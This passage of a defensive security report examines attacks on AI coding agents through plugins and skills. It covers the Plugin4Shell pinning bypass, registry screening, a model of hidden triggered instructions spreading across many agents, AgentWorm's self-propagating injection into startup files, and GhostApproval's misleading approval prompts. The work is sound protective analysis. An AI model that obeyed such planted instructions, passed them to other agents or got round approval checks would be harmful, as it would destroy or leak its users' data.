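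These measures cover files, so the content returned by a linked page or a hosted MCP server can still change, even if, as Red Hat points out, a plugin's configuration pins the server's address.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw that defeated hash pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The flaw affected marketplaces that recorded the hash of a reviewed commit, whereas Red Hat had described plugins that were not pinned at all. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the right commit but never checked that they had received it.

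In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the problem came from Git, the program that retrieves the files. Git allows a branch to have the same name as a commit hash, and when both exist, Git can use the branch instead of the commit. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to supply different files, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but a similar name clash in the next step could make it install something else.

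*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as one line of code that checks which commit is actually on the disk and stops the installation unless it matches the pinned commit.

AIR called the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, without any action from the user. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agents repeated the faulty step, so the attacker's files could reach machines that already had the plugin. The attacker had to control the repository, either by publishing the plugin or by taking over someone else's repository.

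The branch-name version also required a host that accepts such names. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that GitHub rejects them, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. AIR's title refers to millions of affected agents, but probably far fewer were exposed to this version if most plugins, like most skills, are on GitHub. Limiting a marketplace to GitHub doesn't protect Gemini CLI.

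AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Help Net Security reports fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0, but Microsoft had not released one for Copilot when AIR published. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform already blocks the misleading names, and the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Google has retired Gemini CLI and won't fix it. The company advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't have the affected pinning system.

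A marketplace can't fully ensure that installed files match the approved ones, because the agent retrieves the files. An organisation can use its inventory to find machines with unfixed versions, and can check the installed files itself by comparing their hashes with the approved ones. It should repeat the check, because files can change after a correct installation. Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* says that Codex CLI doesn't check skill files again between sessions, and recommends comparing their hashes each time they load. The approved hashes should be stored where the agent can't write, or a malicious skill could have the agent change both the files and the hashes.

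### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

A common plugin standard could have required such checks. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, published one, Agent Plugins 1.0, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that the standard lets an author package skills and MCP servers once for use in several agents.

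The Agent Plugins specification contains some safety rules. When an agent program opens a file supplied by a plugin, it must refuse any path that leads outside the plugin's folder. It must reject a plugin whose description file breaks most of the format's rules. It must encrypt connections to remote MCP servers, and it can't pass a plugin's fixed connection headers to a different site without the user's permission.

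But the specification doesn't require a hash, a signature or any record of where the plugin came from. The description file has an optional version field, but it is ordinary text, and the author can change the code without updating it. A vendor can add a signature in a section reserved for its own agent, but other vendors' agents will ignore it. The path rule doesn't restrict what a plugin's programs do once running, so a program inside the folder may still be able to read the rest of the disk. A plugin that connects to a hosted MCP server can follow every rule and still contain a remote control channel.

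The standard also gives each plugin with a local MCP server a separate data folder, which the agent program must preserve when the plugin updates. The specification recommends using this folder for installed dependencies and generated code. The agent program may delete the folder when the user removes the plugin, but doesn't have to. An auditor who compares only the plugin's own folder with the pinned version would miss any code in the data folder, and updating to a clean version would leave that code in place.

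According to Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project that distributes skills, the standard deliberately omits an installation method and a marketplace format. This is reasonable for a packaging standard, but it means that a plugin's conformance is not evidence that anyone has checked its files. Magpie's marketplace entries point to a labelled release, and users can also install Magpie from a signed release.

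### Screening at the registry

A registry can stop a malicious component before it reaches an organisation's machines. ClawHub introduced automated screening after the early malicious campaigns. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub bundles its files into a package, calculates the package's hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. OpenClaw explains that if VirusTotal has no AI analysis of the package, ClawHub uploads it and a Gemini model examines what its instructions and scripts do. ClawHub automatically approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if suspicious, and blocks the download if malicious.

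ClawHub repeats the scan every day. This can catch malware that antivirus companies learned about after the skill was published, but like other file scans, it misses changed pages.

ClawHub now screens skills with ClawScan, a system in which an OpenAI Codex agent reviews the results from VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, along with each skill's origin and moderation history. The agent rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Each skill also gets a Skill Card that records who published it, where it came from and what it can do. ClawHub verifies this information itself, but Koc and colleagues describe signing as only a proposed step, so their pipeline didn't yet give users a signature to check.

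SkillSpector's findings don't block a skill on their own. Automatic blocking would have removed 48.7% of the 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's dataset, because SkillSpector flagged that many. It also produced data-theft findings for Sage, which ClawHub's audit describes as apparently a genuine security plugin. Sage sends information to outside servers for reputation checks, which can look much like theft.

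ClawScan rated 25,504 skills in the same dataset (38%) as suspicious and 206 as malicious. A company that banned every suspicious skill would lose more than a third of the collection. If it banned only those rated malicious, it would depend heavily on ClawScan to detect malicious skills.

ClawHub's earlier screening failed to block the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found by May 2026, including money-radar and letssendit. Another, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of its README, followed by 22 MB of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files. JFrog disclosed the skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it. A screening system should mark files it can't scan as unchecked rather than clean.

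ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June, so Unit 42's findings don't cover the current system, but they show why an organisation shouldn't automatically approve everything a registry allows. The organisation can use the registry's verdict to reject obvious malware, then review the remaining candidates before adding them to its own mirror.

### Six conditions for harm across many machines

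Screening reduces the number of malicious components, but an organisation also has to plan for one that gets through. Matsuoka models an attack in which many agents carry a hidden destructive instruction that someone later activates. He calls it the "Order 66" scenario, after the order in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its commanders. Damage across many machines requires all six of these conditions:

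- **I:** a harmful rule is present in the agent's model, memory or other software.
- **D:** the rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- **T:** something activates it.
- **A:** the harness or another system lets the agent carry out the action.
- **W:** the action can reach something valuable.
- **U:** the organisation fails to contain the damage and recover in time.

The attack must also reach enough agents. An attacker can ship the rule in advance inside a popular component, or plant it later in shared memory or configuration, and then send a trigger to the agents that have it. Infected agents can also pass the instructions to others.

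Matsuoka writes R_I for enough reach through shipped components, R_S for reach through later planting, R_T for reach of the trigger and R_P for spread between agents. With C standing for all six shared conditions together, the routes are:

- Shipped in advance: C and R_I and R_T
- Planted later: C and R_S and R_T
- Spread between agents: C and R_P

To stop the attack, the organisation has to prevent at least one condition on every route. All three routes contain C, so reliably preventing any one of C's six conditions is enough.

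If the organisation can't guarantee any of those six, it has to limit the attack's reach. It must then block R_P, because nothing else in the third route is left to block. Blocking R_T closes both of the other routes. If it can't block R_T, it has to block R_I and R_S separately. The smallest sufficient sets are therefore:

- any one of I, D, T, A, W or U
- R_T and R_P
- R_I, R_S and R_P.

Each set is minimal, because leaving out any member reopens at least one route. A company that only scans new components, for example, blocks R_I at best and leaves two routes open.

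### Applying the model to a skill with a changeable link

Suppose that 2,000 laptops have the invented release-notes skill described earlier, which has the agent read and follow a style guide on the developer's website. The skill's files contain an instruction to obey that page, which may become harmful, but no harmful rule. The skill fits the model if we count that instruction and the later page together as providing I and T.

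| Condition | How this skill meets it | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| I | The skill requires the agent to follow the page | Copying the reviewed guide into the skill and removing the link |
| D | The instruction stays on the laptops | Removing the skill and everything it left behind |
| T | The page's owner adds a harmful order | Having the agents read a reviewed copy on an internal server |
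| A | The agent can run commands | A check outside the model that refuses dangerous actions |
| W | The agent can delete code and backups | Credentials that allow only the access the task needs |
| U | Nobody can stop the agents or restore the files in time | A way to stop them centrally, and backups they can't alter |

The fixes for I and T are good for this skill, but they don't protect against the next skill with a live link. In Matsuoka's model, a condition is blocked only if it is impossible on every route, whichever component the attacker uses. This favours blocks on A, W and U, which the organisation can enforce without recognising every malicious sentence. Matsuoka warns that a list of permissions doesn't count as a block if the model interprets the list, because the attacker may have taken over the model's decisions.

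If the company can't guarantee A, W or U, it could choose the pair R_T and R_P. It would let agents read only reviewed copies of outside pages, and would filter other routes by which a trigger might arrive, such as email. It would also stop agents from writing to instruction files and memory that other agents load. These restrictions would be difficult for agents whose work involves reading the web.

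The alternative, R_I, R_S and R_P, lets triggers arrive but is meant to keep harmful rules off the machines. The company would have to reject the skill's live link during review, because a signature or hash check would only confirm that the link was still there. It would also have to control every write to lasting memory and configuration, and keep agents from passing instructions to each other. If the style guide had already led an agent to save a harmful note, blocking the website would not remove the note.

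AgentWorm, the study of OpenClaw's instruction files, gives some evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. According to Matsuoka, its tests showed that one message could make an agent save malicious instructions in its startup file and send them to other agents. A disposable sandbox that kept the agent from writing to the real configuration cut the success rate of the full infection chain to zero. The most effective written warning to the agent only reduced overall success from 65% to 37%.

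### How agents can infect each other

Separating agents into groups doesn't prevent spread if the groups still exchange files. Matsuoka gives an invented example with networked agents and more isolated ones. On average, an infected networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated agents before someone removes it. An infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones.

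Within either group, each infection produces fewer than one new infection, so the outbreak would die out if the groups were separate. But infections can also pass from one group to the other and back. When the rates within the groups, a and d, are both below 1, an outbreak still tends to grow if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d),

where b and c are the rates between the groups. Here bc is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, while (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.45) is 0.1375, so it grows by about 9% per generation in the long run. Halving the infections from networked to isolated agents, from 0.40 to 0.20, reduces bc to 0.11 and is enough to make the outbreak die out.

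The numbers aren't estimates for any real organisation, but the formula implies that if isolated agents read files that networked agents wrote, and networked agents later use the results, the company should check both transfers. Neither transfer has to be perfectly safe to stop sustained spread, although a page that all the agents read can still reach them directly.

### Has this happened?

Matsuoka found no public incident up to 5 August 2026 in which a hidden rule in many agents led to destruction across them, but he did find incidents that completed parts of that chain. In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code, but a syntax error kept it from running. In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that compromised 796 npm packages, carried code to destroy a user's files if it couldn't steal credentials or spread.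 The worm was ordinary software that didn't need a model to follow instructions.

Matsuoka stresses that evidence that each step can work doesn't establish that an attacker can combine them. The steps may also become less likely to succeed when an attacker needs all of them at once. But his finding concerns coordinated destruction and applies much less to theft. Attackers can steal credentials from many machines at once without a hidden rule that waits for a trigger, as they did through the LiteLLM releases.

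Matsuoka notes that stealing data through an agent requires access to a secret, a trigger, an action the agent may take, a way out of the network and someone to receive the data. Backups can restore deleted files but can't make a stolen password secret again, so limiting network access matters more against theft.

### What the controls cost

A network allowlist lets agents contact only approved addresses. It can block instructions from unknown sites and stop stolen data from being sent out. However, it hinders research agents and others that need to visit sites nobody listed in advance. Choosing which addresses to approve is also difficult, because programmers need GitHub and attackers publish there too.

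Network limits can also block security fixes. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* covers GhostApproval, a flaw that let malicious projects trick coding agents into changing files outside the project folder. Amazon's fix for Q Developer installed automatically unless the customer's network settings blocked it. A company can allow connections to the vendor's update server, but that leaves the vendor's own channel open.

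Limiting permissions works even if nobody knows which component is malicious. An agent that can only read a repository can't delete it. But people then have to do some of the agent's work themselves or approve it. Frequent approval requests take time, and users may stop reading them.

GhostApproval also showed that a request for approval can be misleading. Claude Code detected that a file was a link to its own settings, but its approval request showed only the file's harmless project name. Windsurf changed the file before the accept and reject buttons appeared. Anthropic didn't accept the finding as a flaw, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but newer versions of Claude Code follow the link to its real destination. An approval step gives the user control only if it shows the true target and the harness waits for the user's answer before making the change.

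A component may also have broader permissions than it needs. Vaughan notes that Codex CLI applies its sandbox settings to a whole session, so trusted and untrusted plugins in that session have the same access. Users can run them in separate sessions, though this is somewhat less convenient.

Freezing versions keeps a reviewed component from changing, but it also leaves known flaws in place. In the case of Plugin4Shell, a company that had frozen Claude Code at a version earlier than 2.1.179 would have kept the faulty check on its pinned plugins.

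One compromise is a waiting period, in which the company installs a new release only after it has been public for a set time, in the hope that someone else will notice any problem first. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for about 40 minutes. It would not have helped with the fake Paperclip skills, which stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. But waiting a month to update every component would leave known flaws unpatched for that long.

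The delay should therefore be longer for a simple skill with no live links, which can stay unchanged for months, than for a harness, which needs urgent fixes within days or sooner. Tighter credentials and protected backups should come first, because they limit the damage from both bad updates and flaws the company hasn't yet fixed.
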